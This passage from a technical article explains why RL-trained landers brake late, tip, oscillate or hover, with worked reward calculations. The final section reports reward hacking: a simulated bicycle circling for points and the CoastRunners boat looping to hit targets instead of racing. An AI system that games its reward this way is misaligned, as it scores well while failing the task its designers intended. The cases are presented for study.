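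v_ref(h) = √(2 · a_plan · h)

Chowdhury and Joshi use this reference in both of their papers, with a planned deceleration of 0.0078 units per frame squared. That is 60% of the 0.013 an upright rocket can reach at its nominal full thrust. Near the ground, the reference stays at 0.07 units per frame instead of falling to zero.

| Height above the pad | Reference speed (units per frame) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 3.95 |
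| 300 units | 2.16 |
| 100 units | 1.25 |
| 10 units | 0.39 |
| 1 unit | 0.12 |
| Ground | 0.07 |

At each decision, the reward subtracts a penalty for any descent faster than the reference:

penalty = 0.4 · min(excess / (v_ref + 0.2), 2)

The penalty for exceeding the reference speed by 0.5 units per frame is 0.14 points at a height of 100 units and 0.62 points at a height of 1 (calculated, before the scaling applied to all rewards). It applies as soon as the rocket exceeds the reference speed, so learning doesn't depend on linking a crash to a decision 90 steps earlier. This term does not penalize descending more slowly than the reference speed, but a separate term discourages near-hovering.

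The penalty for exceeding the speed limit can still be smaller than the reward for progress. A rocket approaching the pad at 1 unit per frame earns 0.24 points per decision for progress, but loses only 0.14 for falling 0.5 units per frame too fast at a height of 100. The total reward for progress depends on the distance covered, so descending faster mainly earns those points sooner. With discounting and a time penalty, falling slightly too fast can still increase the overall return.

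The successful rockets touched down at 0.109 units per frame on average, and 95% of them landed at 0.147 or less, well under the limit of 0.20. We would expect this if the penalty works.

The landing routine in *lunar_lander.py* uses a straight line instead of a square-root curve. When the craft is upright and directly above the pad, the routine fires the main engine if the downward speed exceeds about 1.125 times the height plus 0.75, in units per second (converted from the scaled readings). The straight line requires the hardest braking high up, where the craft is fastest, while the square-root curve requires the same braking all the way down.

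*Prediction-Informed Landing Window Planning for UAV Landing on USV* (2026) studies drones landing on uncrewed vessels in rough seas. Its reward function subtracts the square of the difference between the drone's descent speed and a target speed that depends on height, so the drone loses points for descending too slowly as well as too fast. An error of 0.5 metres per second subtracts 0.25 points per step, while success at the end adds 5,000 points and failure subtracts 2,000.

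Training can fail even with a good reference. In *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, policies guided by planned velocities reached 90% success in still air after 20,000 steps, compared with 520,000 for PPO on the standard reward. But PPO failed to learn to land when the same guidance signal served as its reward. This may be because PPO adds up rewards over many later steps, while the successful method scores each action only by its immediate effect on the velocities. The signal also measures how much each action reduces the deviation from the plan, whereas the rocket's penalty measures the size of the excess.

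### What the speed limit assumes about thrust and mass

The square-root formula assumes that the craft can achieve the planned deceleration throughout the descent. Chowdhury and Joshi warn that wind, tilt, engine lag, fuel use and command delay all change the actual deceleration, so they treat the reference as guidance, not a guarantee. Their 40% reserve can cover substantial losses of deceleration. With an engine 6% weaker than nominal, the largest shortfall in the simulator's thrust setting, an upright rocket could still decelerate at 0.0118, above the planned 0.0078. With a nominal engine, it could lean by up to about 42° and still achieve the planned deceleration at full thrust. These calculations ignore air resistance and misaligned thrust.

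Errors in thrust matter more when the engine is barely stronger than gravity. If DreamLander's engine were 10% weaker, the net deceleration would fall by 23%, and stopping from 10 metres per second would take 52 metres instead of 40. An unexpectedly heavy craft would have the same problem. *DreamLander* keeps the mass constant, but a real craft would become lighter as it burned propellant and would brake harder at full thrust. A stopping distance based on the starting mass would therefore be longer than necessary, which is the safer error. The rocket simulator represents this effect by raising thrust by up to 15% as the tank empties, but successful flights used so little fuel that the average gain was only about 2.5%.

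Gaudet and colleagues raised a related objection to systems that plan a trajectory separately and then try to follow it. The plan may require more acceleration than the engines can deliver, or a faster turn than the craft can make. They instead trained a single policy to choose the thrust of each engine directly. A speed reference in the reward restores part of a plan, but the policy can depart from it and incur a penalty.

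### The same mistake without flight training

Late braking also occurs in controllers that have had no reinforcement learning on the flying task. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) tested language models on tasks rebuilt from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The models saw screenshots and replied with key presses and mouse movements. In the flying tasks, they had to take off, complete an objective, land and remain stopped for two seconds.

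None of the six models completed a flying task in the basic test. With software that managed a longer history of play, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed any. It succeeded in 2 of 24 attempts, compared with 11 of 24 for experienced human players (calculated from the reported percentages). These rates cover whole missions, so they don't show how often the landing caused a failure.

In one recorded approach, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was flying an aircraft 18.6 metres above the ground near the runway and descending at 9.3 metres per second. It reduced the throttle for a full second, which barely changed the descent rate and left the aircraft at 9.4 metres, still descending at 9.2 metres per second. The model then briefly raised the nose, but the aircraft crashed. By the stopping formula (v²/2h), bringing the descent to zero would have required an average deceleration of 2.3 m/s² before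 that second and 4.5 m/s² after it.

About two seconds before impact, the model chose an ineffective correction and held it for the longest time the interface allowed. Slow computation did not cause the crash, because the game paused while the model worked out each reply.

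## Why does a lander tip over, spin or oscillate?

A lander steers by leaning, and it can tip over if it reverses a lean too late. The main engine pushes along the axis of the hull. To move right, the craft leans right and fires; to stop, it leans left and fires again. If the engine produces an acceleration T at a tilt θ, then

sideways acceleration = T·sin θ

upward acceleration = T·cos θ − g

A LunarLander craft that leans at an angle θ while descending at a steady speed accelerates sideways at g·tan θ, which is about 3.1 units per second squared at 17° (0.3 radians). Leaning also leaves less of the thrust to hold the craft up. The main engine has to fire on 57% of steps when the craft is upright, 62% at 23°, 81% at 45° and every step at 55°. Beyond that, the craft falls faster and faster even at full thrust (calculated from the constants in *lunar_lander.py*).

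In the standard version, the lander cannot turn and brake in the same step because only one engine can fire at a time. A side engine gives the lander an angular acceleration of about 5 radians per second squared. The fastest swing from 17° on one side to 17° on the other takes 0.7 seconds, during which the main engine is off and the lander gains about 7 units per second of downward speed. A gentler swing of 1.3 seconds needs only ten side-engine steps and leaves the rest for braking, but the controller has to start it sooner. These figures are all calculated.

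### From a late correction to a tumble

Suppose the craft starts 4 units to the left of the pad's centre with no sideways speed, and leans 17° to the right while its descent speed stays constant. If it could reverse its lean instantly, the right moment would be halfway, 2 units from the centre. This table, calculated from the formulas above, shows the effect of reversing later.

| Delay in reversing the lean | Sideways speed at that moment | Overshoot with a 17° lean | Lean needed to stop at the centre |
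|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 units/s | 0 | 17° |
| 0.15 s | 4.0 units/s | 1.1 units | 29° |
| 0.3 s | 4.4 units/s | 2.4 units | 51° |
| 0.4 s | 4.8 units/s | 3.3 units | 73° |

With a 0.3-second delay, the craft either misses the pad or has to lean so far that its main engine fires on about 91% of steps, which leaves very few steps for turning. With a 0.4-second delay, it can't stop at the centre without losing control of its descent.

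A policy that reacts only to position does worse, because it reverses its lean only after crossing the centre. If it starts at a distance D, accelerates sideways at a rate a, and reacts with a delay τ, it comes to a stop on the other side at a distance of

D + 2vτ + aτ², where v = √(2aD)

This is always greater than D, so every swing is wider than the last. With the same lean and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the craft starts 4 units out, swings to 7.3 units on the other side, and would then swing to 11.6, past the edge of the world at 10. Its top sideways speed rises from 5.9 to 7.6 units per second.

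The tumble starts when the controller leans harder to catch up. A craft at 51° has to turn back through a large angle before touchdown, and the fastest turn reaches a spin of about 2 radians per second halfway through. If the side engine stops that spin too late, the craft passes through upright and leans the other way. When it reaches the ground leaning, one leg lands first, and the force on that leg gives the hull another turn. (The weather study still counted a rocket leaning at 50.71° as a success.)

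### How LunarLander scores a spin

The reward deducts 100 points per radian of tilt but has no term for spin. A craft that turns away from upright at 1 radian per second loses 2 points per step, then regains them as it turns back. Rocking from side to side therefore loses almost no points except for fuel, and firing a side engine on every step loses only 1.5 points per second. With everything else equal, a craft swinging rapidly through upright also has the same potential as one that is upright and still. But each foot is about one unit from the centre of the hull, so at touchdown a spin of 1 radian per second makes one foot hit the ground about 1 unit per second faster (all calculated).

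The score for a complete turn depends on how the simulator counts angles. *lunar_lander.py* takes the angle directly from Box2D, the physics engine, and doesn't reset it after a full turn. If Box2D keeps a running count, a craft that has turned over once and is upright again has an angle of 2π, and its potential is about 628 points lower than if it had never turned. The Farama Foundation's version history is consistent with this, because version 3 widened the declared range of angles from ±π to ±2π, which would be unnecessary if readings stopped at half a turn. If so, the example landing that scored 260 points would score about −370 after one full turn, even though it looked identical at the end and still earned the final +100.

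The documentation also lists two bugs that affect rotation. The first is that the side thrusters' position on the hull changes with the craft's orientation, so the same firing produces a different torque at different tilts. The version 2 source uses 17 on one axis and 14 on the other to place the thruster. The torque is about 4% higher than its upright value at a tilt of 0.4 radians and about a quarter higher when the craft is on its side (calculated). A 4% error is unlikely to start a spin, but the larger error could make it harder to recover a craft that has already rolled over, particularly if its controller was designed for constant torque.

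The second bug is that the tilt and spin readings use inconsistent units. The tilt reading is in radians, but the spin reading has to be multiplied by 2.5 to give radians per second. A neural network can learn to correct for a fixed factor, but a designer who adds a spin penalty may not notice the factor, and a penalty on the square of the reading would then be 6.25 times weaker than intended.

The optional wind makes rotation harder to control because it also applies a random torque. At the default setting, this torque can reach about a third of what a side engine produces (calculated).

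### How the hand-written controller stays upright

The landing routine in *lunar_lander.py* avoids late reversals by including sideways speed in its target tilt. Converted to real units, with positive angles meaning a lean to the left, its two rules are:

target tilt = 0.05·x + 0.2·vₓ, limited to ±0.4 radians

turn command = 0.5·(target tilt − θ) − 0.4·ω

Here x is the distance right of the pad's centre, vₓ is the speed to the right, and ω is the spin. A craft 4 units left of the pad starts to lean back as soon as it moves right at more than 1 unit per second. The craft in the earlier example reached 3.5 units per second before it reversed. With this routine, the craft takes longer to arrive but never depends on a perfectly timed reversal.

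A comment beside the limit of 0.4 radians (about 23°) calls any greater tilt bad. At that tilt, full thrust still leaves 6.1 units per second squared for braking, compared with 7.5 for an upright craft (calculated). The last term of the turn command damps the spin. A craft at its target tilt gets a correction once it turns faster than 0.125 radians per second, well before it has leaned far. If the craft needs to brake and turn at once, the routine fires the engine with the larger command. Once either leg touches the ground, the routine stops commanding turns and only slows the descent.

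A learned policy could find similar rules, but the reward doesn't require them. A designer can impose a tilt limit with run-time assurance, a separate monitor that overrides unsafe actions.

### Two cases of wrong rotation

Liu (2021), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations*, describes the same chain of events in LunarLander. The controller learned from a person's corrections instead of a reward. When the person pressed an arrow key, the program added a fixed amount to the craft's current vertical or angular velocity and treated the result as the desired state. It then used a learned model of the craft to choose the action that should bring the craft closest to that state, and trained the policy on that action.

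In early trials, the craft often tilted suddenly, picked up too much sideways speed and failed. Liu blamed overly strong corrections to the angular velocity, and corrected rotation by a smaller fixed amount than vertical speed. The revised controller solved the task in most of its 500 test flights. Liu doesn't report how often the earlier version failed, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The case supports the physical explanation that tilt produces sideways speed, but doesn't show that a reward function would cause the same overcorrection.

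Liu found a similar problem with a simulated robot arm, which kept swinging back and forth around its target. Large corrections made it overshoot, but small ones from the start were too weak for it to learn the task. Using large corrections first and small ones near the target, along with a stop signal, removed the oscillation.

In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity*, Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2021) used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a four-legged robot to turn itself in free fall by moving its legs. When the simulated robot could rotate about all three axes, it quickly learned to turn its body by moving its feet, but it often turned the wrong way. Its reward fell below what it would have earned by staying still, and it learned to turn the right way only about halfway through training. Rudin and colleagues think this probably happened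 because rotation about one axis strongly affects rotation about the others.

Training was steadier when the robot also had to land. The paper suggests that this was because turning the wrong way would cause a crash, which gave the robot a strong incentive to learn the right direction. If so, a robot can learn attitude control better from a clear final failure than from a penalty on orientation alone. But the landing task also changed other parts of the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crashing.

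A spin may come from the simulator rather than the policy. In one simulator that Rudin and colleagues tried, the robot started turning in the wrong direction and kept turning after its feet had stopped, although its total angular momentum should have been zero. The error came from a crude method of advancing the physics from step to step, and a more accurate method removed it. On the physical robot, noisy measurements of angular velocity made a jumping policy unstable, and a policy trained without that measurement was far more stable.

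### Penalising jerky commands

Oscillation can appear in the craft's path, as in the widening swings above, or in the engine commands alone. A heavy craft may fly almost straight while its controller switches the engines rapidly. On a real vehicle, this switching wastes energy and wears out parts.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can happen even in a trivial task. A policy had to follow a target, and the ideal action was simply to move by the remaining distance. The trained policies instead tended to use one of two extreme actions, overshot and oscillated around the target. Their remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), subtracts two penalties from the quantity J that training normally maximises:

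J − λ_T·‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ − λ_S·‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The first penalty compares π(s) with the action in the next state, s′, which discourages sudden changes over time. The second compares π(s) with the action in s̄, which is s with a little random noise added, so that small sensor errors don't produce large changes in the command. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the penalties' strengths. Both penalties apply directly to the policy during training and leave the reward unchanged.

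On a real drone, a controller trained with CAPS drew an average of 4.9 amperes, compared with 22.9 for an earlier learned controller, and nearly eliminated rapid oscillation. But the average error in following the pilot's commands rose from 5.2 to 9.3 degrees per second. The two controllers were also trained with different rewards, so the CAPS penalties may not account for the whole difference.

Filtering the commands after training is an alternative, but it adds a lag that was absent during training. When Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a policy trained for the simple tracking task, some caused mild overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control.

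The results on LunarLander are less impressive than those on the drone. Ahn, Lee and colleagues retested CAPS on the continuous version in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and proposed a simpler method, CATS. CATS keeps only the penalty on changes over time and steadily increases the penalty's weight from zero during training. The table compares average scores and the change in roughness, a measure of how much rapid variation the commands contain (percentages calculated from the published values).

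| Study | Algorithm and penalty | Score without → with | Change in roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore and colleagues | DDPG, CAPS | 217 → 182 | −52% |
| Mysore and colleagues | TD3, CAPS | 271 → 270 | −56% |
| Mysore and colleagues | SAC, CAPS | 278 → 282 | −6% |
| Mysore and colleagues | PPO, CAPS | 169 → 141 | −12% |
| Ahn and colleagues | SAC, CAPS | 276 → 269 | −16% |
| Ahn and colleagues | PPO, CAPS | 221 → 206 | +2% |
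| Ahn and colleagues | SAC, CATS | 276 → 278 | −54% |
| Ahn and colleagues | PPO, CATS | 221 → 227 | −7% |

DDPG, TD3 and SAC are other algorithms for continuous actions. With PPO, which most of the rocket studies use, neither method made a clear difference on this task, since the confidence intervals for CATS and plain PPO overlap. A competing method, LipsNet++, made PPO's commands about 31% smoother, but its average score dropped to 135.

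Ahn and colleagues also suggest why CATS might resist sensor noise without the second penalty. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove a limit on the average difference between such actions. Whether nearby states share next states depends on the task. With SAC on LunarLander, CATS remained more sensitive to noise than several methods that target noise directly.

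Other recent studies disagree about what to penalise:

- Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the smoothest control in four simulated tasks by penalising the third derivative of the actions.
- In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, CAPS only partly restored smoothness. Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the rate at which actions vary, suppressed rapid variation more consistently.
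- *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) suggests that some earlier successes were side effects of smoothing the value estimates, not the policy itself.

None of these three findings comes from a landing task.

### When full-on, full-off control is the right answer

Abrupt switching is not always a fault. The Farama Foundation's documentation cites Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about optimal control, to argue that it is optimal to run LunarLander's engine at full throttle or turn it off. It gives this as the reason for the on-off actions. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains when this argument holds.

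When the effect of an action is proportional to its size, the best action a between −1 and 1 at each moment is the one that maximises k·a − c(a), where k measures how useful a push would be and c(a) is the penalty for making it.

| Cost of the action | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | Full force in one direction or the other |
| Proportional to its size, like fuel | Nothing if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise full force |
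| Proportional to its square, like energy | Usually something in between |

In the first two cases, the quantity to maximise is made up of straight-line segments, so its highest point is at an extreme or at zero. LunarLander's fuel penalty is proportional to throttle, which makes it an example of the second case. In the continuous version, a craft can hold a steady descent with 57% throttle on every step or full throttle on 57% of steps, for the same fuel penalty (calculated). The penalty therefore gives the policy no reason to prefer smooth thrust. The on-off rule has an exception when k is exactly at a switching point, where the condition doesn't determine the best action.

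Seyde and colleagues restricted several learning algorithms, including PPO, to extreme actions on simulated robots. These policies generally did as well as ordinary ones, which often chose extreme actions anyway. Both kinds coped about equally well with sensor noise and delay. One possible reason is that a robot's inertia smooths out the switching between extremes. The result may not apply to a lander, because its main engine can only push one way and its sideways motion depends on its tilt.

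Penalising large actions can also prevent learning. On tasks with rare rewards, ordinary policies reduced the penalty by barely moving, so they never found the reward. Policies restricted to extreme actions kept exploring and solved the tasks. This problem may help explain why CATS, which starts with no penalty, preserved performance better than a constant penalty in most of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons.

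In a vertical landing, the on-off plan that uses the least fuel is to fire the engine at the last moment, which left DreamLander's craft a margin of only 4 centimetres. This plan is optimal only if the controller knows the craft's height, speed and thrust exactly. A designer can therefore accept on-off engines and still require the controller to start braking early, limit tilt and damp spin.

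## Why does a lander hover and never land?

A lander hovers when training has assigned a higher value to staying in the air than to trying to land. LunarLander gives no reward for hovering and deducts points for fuel use, but the crash penalty can be larger than the total fuel penalty. When it is, hovering is the better choice for a policy that still crashes often.

### What hovering costs

An upright craft hovers with its main engine firing on the same 57% of steps as in a steady descent, which costs about 0.17 points per step (all figures here are calculated from the constants in *lunar_lander.py*). A craft that hovers indefinitely therefore has a discounted cost of

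0.17 / (1 − γ)

which is about 17 points at γ = 0.99. An attempt to land earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

Leaving the shaping reward aside, the attempt beats a cost of 17 only if p is above about 41%. The break-even odds depend heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Cost of hovering for 1,000 steps | Odds of landing above which an attempt pays |
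|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 | 41% |
| 0.995 | 34 | 33% |
| 0.998 | 74 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 109 | any |

With a discount factor of 0.999, hovering until the time limit gives a lower return than crashing immediately, so trying to land is better than hovering even if the lander is certain to crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering gives a higher return for a policy early in training, because it crashes almost every time it tries to land.

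The policy may then stop improving. PPO learns only from the policy's own recent flights, and if the lander hovers in all of them, there are no landings to learn from. DQN keeps taking some random actions, but these are unlikely to produce the long run of suitable actions that a landing requires.

A reliable landing is still much better than hovering at any of these discount factors, but a low discount factor shrinks the difference when the landing is far off. For a craft 300 steps from a certain landing, landing is worth about 138 points more than hovering at γ = 0.999 but only about 6 points more at 0.99, a difference easily lost in the noise of training.

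The shaping reward affects where the craft stops. A descending craft earns points for approaching the pad, while a motionless craft has a constant potential and earns no shaping reward. Suppose that a failed attempt hits the ground at 5 units per second. A craft hovering 6.67 units above the pad then gains on average by trying to land if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. A craft 2 units up has already collected most of the points for approaching, so it must succeed more than 42% of the time. (These figures use the hovering penalty at γ = 0.99 and ignore the time the descent takes.) A policy that lands 30% of its attempts would therefore gain by descending from 6.67 units, but would then do better to hover at 2 units than to try to land. This may be why a hovering lander tends to hover low.

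### On the ground but never at rest

A craft can also touch down gently and never receive the +100 for landing. Box2D must first put the motionless hull to sleep, but every engine firing in *lunar_lander.py* pushes the hull and wakes it. A craft that keeps pulsing an engine while standing on the pad can therefore stay awake until the time limit. This is inferred from the code, not from a recorded flight.

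The fuel penalty for these pulses is small. If the craft that scored 260 points in the example touched down at step 300 and then fired a side engine on every tenth step, it would lose about 2 points for fuel and 100 for the missing bonus. It would finish with about 158 points, below the threshold for a solution, even though it was standing upright in the middle of the pad.

The bonus is much larger than anything the pulses could earn, so the reward doesn't favor continuing them. A more likely cause is that training included few examples of what happens when the lander stops firing. Suppose Box2D needed 25 consecutive still steps, or half a second, and any firing restarted the count. A policy that chose randomly at each step and did nothing 90% of the time would take about 130 steps on average to settle. If it did nothing 75% of the time, it would take about 5,300 steps, far longer than an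 episode (both figures calculated for this illustration). A policy that still explores after touchdown could therefore land many times in training without receiving the bonus.

Wind doesn't cause the same problem, because the code applies it only while both legs are off the ground. The last observation before the timeout is enough to distinguish a pulsing craft from a hovering one. If both leg readings are 1, the craft had already landed.

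### What the time limit does to learned values

LunarLander's eight observed numbers don't include the time elapsed or remaining, so the policy can't base its actions on whether 900 steps are left or 9. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains how the missing time information can distort what an algorithm learns.

As with DQN, the algorithm moves each value towards a target made up of the reward r and, unless the flight has truly ended, the discounted value v(s′) of the next state:

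target = r at a true ending

target = r + γ·v(s′) otherwise

The common mistake is to treat a timeout as a true ending and leave later rewards out of the target. With γ = 0.999, a craft that hovered forever would accumulate a discounted penalty of about 172 points, so the target for the last step before the time limit should be about −172. An algorithm that makes this mistake uses −0.17 instead, which counts only the penalty for that step.

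The same hovering state then receives conflicting targets, and the learned value settles between them. Pardo and colleagues note that to an agent which stays in one place for a whole episode of T steps, each step appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode. Applied to LunarLander with one-step updates, this makes the estimated cost of hovering

0.17 / (1 − γ·(1 − 1/1,000))

or about 86 points, half the correct figure. An attempt to land would then seem worthwhile only above odds of 7%, when it should have been worthwhile at any odds. At γ = 0.99, the error is much smaller, because the estimate falls only from about 17 to 16 (all calculated).

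Pardo and colleagues give two remedies, depending on the purpose of the time limit. If the limit exists only to restart the simulation, the algorithm should treat a timeout as an interruption and include the rewards expected after it, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. Such limits are useful for batching flights and varying the learner's experience, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. If the deadline is part of the task, a timeout is a true ending, and the policy should receive the remaining time as an extra input.

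If LunarLander's policy had a clock, under the present reward it would become less likely to attempt a landing as time ran out, because missing the deadline carries no penalty. At the start of the episode, an attempt is worthwhile whatever its chance of success. With 200 steps left and γ = 0.999, hovering to the end loses only about 31 points, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 34%.

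Pardo and colleagues trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds for each. Including the remaining time significantly improved performance and stability. With a discount factor of 0.99, standard PPO often performed as well at first but then stopped improving on some tasks. They attribute this to more episodes ending at the time limit as a policy gets better at staying upright. Similarly, once a lander learns to hover, all its flights end at the time limit.

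The bootstrapping remedy also worked well on a one-legged hopping robot, which learned to hop for at least a million steps after training on episodes of only 200. None of these tasks involves landing, so the results support the general account of time limits but don't show how often the mistake makes a lander hover.

The distortion can also make a policy move when it should stay put. In a small grid world with episodes of three steps, Pardo and colleagues placed rewards of 50 and 20 in opposite corners and subtracted one point per move. The policy that wasn't given the remaining time always headed for the nearest reward, even when it couldn't arrive before the episode ended. The policy that was given the time stayed put in those cases. Whether mishandled timeouts encourage waiting or moving depends on whether the future rewards they erase would have been negative or positive.

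Older code is particularly prone to treating a timeout as a true ending. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that versions of Gym before 0.26 returned a single "done" signal for both. Newer code can have the same problem. In *Fancy Lunar Landers*, a blog post about modified versions of the benchmark, the code for an upside-down hover merges the separate signals for timeouts and true endings, so the learner would treat any timeout as a true ending.

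### When the reward pays for hovering

In standard LunarLander, hovering is only the higher-scoring of two bad outcomes, but a designer can also reward it directly. *Fancy Lunar Landers* did so deliberately to train an ordinary upright hover. It replaced the whole reward, including the fuel penalty, crash penalty and landing bonus, with two terms: up to 0.2 points per step for staying near the centre line, and up to 0.5 for staying near a height of 6.67 units. The post reports that the craft learned to hover very well, but gives no measurements.

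The same reward term could do harm if a designer added it to the standard reward function to encourage a steady approach. Hovering at the chosen height would then earn about 0.53 points per step after fuel. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the discounted total is about 53 points, less than a landing bonus of 100 received immediately. With γ = 0.999 over 1,000 steps, it is about 334, more than even a perfect landing earns (calculated). Raising the discount factor therefore helps when a lander hovers because it is avoiding a crash, but it makes hovering more attractive when hovering itself earns points.

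Pardo and colleagues saw similar behavior in their experiments. Some of their locomotion tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. When PPO was trained without discounting and could not observe the time, it learned in one case to stay in place and collect at least that bonus.

### Faulty reward or failed search

The Optimization Verification test, which Ng (2018) describes in *Machine Learning Yearning*, shows which of these problems a hovering lander has when a video of it can't. His example is a helicopter that has to land with its engine off. A learning algorithm lands it less smoothly and apparently less safely than a human pilot does, and the designer has to decide whether to work on the algorithm or the reward.

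The test scores both flights with the reward function used in training:

- If the pilot's flight scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the algorithm failed to find the better one. The designer should improve the algorithm.
- If the pilot's flight scores the same or lower, the reward fails to prefer the better flight. The designer should change the reward.

For this test, the pilot only has to fly clearly better than the learned policy, not perfectly. LunarLander includes a hand-written landing routine that is suitable, so the designer can run it and the hovering policy from the same starting positions and compare their returns.

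Suppose the policy hovers 2 units above the pad, while the routine lands from there in 150 steps, burning fuel at the same rate as in a hover. At γ = 0.99 and without shaping, landing is worth about +9 points and hovering −17 (calculated). Since landing earns more, the problem is in the search rather than the reward. If the training records contain almost no rewards of +100, the policy never explored far enough to find a landing. If they contain many, the algorithm found landings but failed to learn from them.

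Hovering and landing have to be compared by discounted return, because that is what training maximises. In the example with a reward for hovering, the undiscounted score over 1,000 steps would be about 528 for hovering and 100 for an immediate landing, which suggests that the reward is faulty. At γ = 0.99, however, the discounted return is 53 for hovering and 100 for landing. A policy that hovers after training with that discount factor has missed the better option, even though its printed, undiscounted score is higher.

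A single flight can also give a misleading result, so Ng recommends applying the test to many errors and counting how many it attributes to each cause. For a lander, the reference should also fly under the same wind and noise as the learned controller. If even a good controller landed only 30% of the time in a severe storm, hovering would be the correct choice at γ = 0.99, and the designer would have to decide whether a crash should be penalized so much more than a timeout.

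The test assumes that the policy hovers in the conditions it trained in. In the wind experiment described earlier, policies trained in still air without LunarLander's reward often timed out before touching the ground, and comparing scores under that reward would not explain the timeouts. In slides for a Stanford course, Ng first checks for a related problem, a controller that flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter. He attributes that failure to the simulator.

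### DreamLander's low hover

*DreamLander* attributes collisions with uneven ground to the craft hovering low and sliding sideways. This is a milder form of the problem, because every flight after training ended within 40 seconds, well within the 90-second limit.

The paper attributes this behaviour to the shaping reward, which depends on distance from the target. The craft starts about 140 metres up but at most 20 metres to the side along each axis, so descending reduces the distance much faster than moving sideways. From 140 metres up and 20 metres to one side, a metre of descent reduces it about seven times as much as a metre of sideways movement (calculated).

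*DreamLander* includes two countermeasures. One is a weighted distance:

distance = √(x² + y² + 0.6·z²)

where z is the height. This reduces the ratio from 7 to about 4. With a 20-metre offset, sideways progress becomes the more valuable of the two below a height of 33 metres, instead of 20 (calculated). The change is in the right direction, but descending first still earns points faster.

A more basic limitation is that, as in LunarLander, the undiscounted shaping rewards cancel along the way, so a direct approach and a descent followed by a slide earn the same shaping reward. The weights can affect the order of the movements only through discounting, which favours early gains, or by changing how training progresses. If the rest of the reward also scored the two paths about equally, the reward would be at fault under Ng's test, because a tie counts against it.

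The other countermeasure penalizes the lander for using its thrusters while hovering above the landing zone, to approximate shutting the engines down just before contact. The paper doesn't define hovering numerically, and its table of parameters omits the size of the penalty. The slide also happens before the lander reaches the landing zone, where the penalty applies.

A general penalty on thrust might have discouraged the slide, but its strength is unclear too. The published weight is 0.001 per unit of force. If the unit is the newton, the penalty for hovering is about 24 points per decision, more than the 20 points for a basic landing. If the code first scales the thrust so that its maximum is 1, the penalty is only about 0.0006 points per decision (both figures are calculated). The second reading fits the craft's behaviour better, because losing 24 points ten times a second would have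 strongly discouraged hovering.

The paper calls the remaining hover undesirable and leaves fixing it to future tuning of the reward. It reports no flights without the weighted distance or the hover penalty, so it is unknown how much either helped.

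## What does reward hacking look like in simulated control tasks?

In the clearest cases of reward hacking, the unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended one, so better training makes it more likely. The flaw may be in the reward formula or in the simulator, which can give a high score to physically impossible behaviour. A lander that hovers is usually a less clear case, because landing would earn more if the policy could do it reliably.

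### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm used a form of Sarsa to train a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. Their first reward gave points for riding towards the goal but subtracted nothing for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

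As a hypothetical example, suppose the bicycle earned one point for each metre it moved closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and lost none for moving farther away. Riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 points, and then the points would stop. Each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius would take the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres farther away, earning 60 points. After 17 laps, the circling bicycle would have 1,020 points.

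Discounting complicates this explanation. A straight ride earns one point per metre from the start, while circling earns about a third of that on average. At γ = 0.99, the straight ride has the higher discounted return whenever the goal is more than about 38 decisions away (calculated by averaging over positions on the circle). Training with that discount factor should have favoured riding straight, if the learner could do it.

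Randløv and Alstrøm also observed that a bicycle is physically very stable when ridden in circles of a certain radius, so a policy that had not yet learned to steer to the goal could circle without falling and earn points on every lap. The fault was visible in the bicycle's path but not in its score. The usual remedy is potential-based shaping, under which a complete lap earns no net points.

### A boat that never finished the race

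*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, a controller trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's own score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats.

The trained boat stayed in an isolated lagoon, turning in a wide circle and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, no boat could score as high by completing the course normally. The reward was therefore at fault by the test Ng proposed for the helicopter, and a better learning algorithm would not have produced a boat that raced.

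OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing performance, assuming that the score reflected finishing the race. Anyone watching could see the boat catch fire, hit other boats and go the wrong way around the track, but its score alone would have made it look like an excellent racer.

DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In LunarLander, an agent can't accumulate shaping reward by repeating a loop, because the gains and losses cancel each time around.

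### A brick turned upside down

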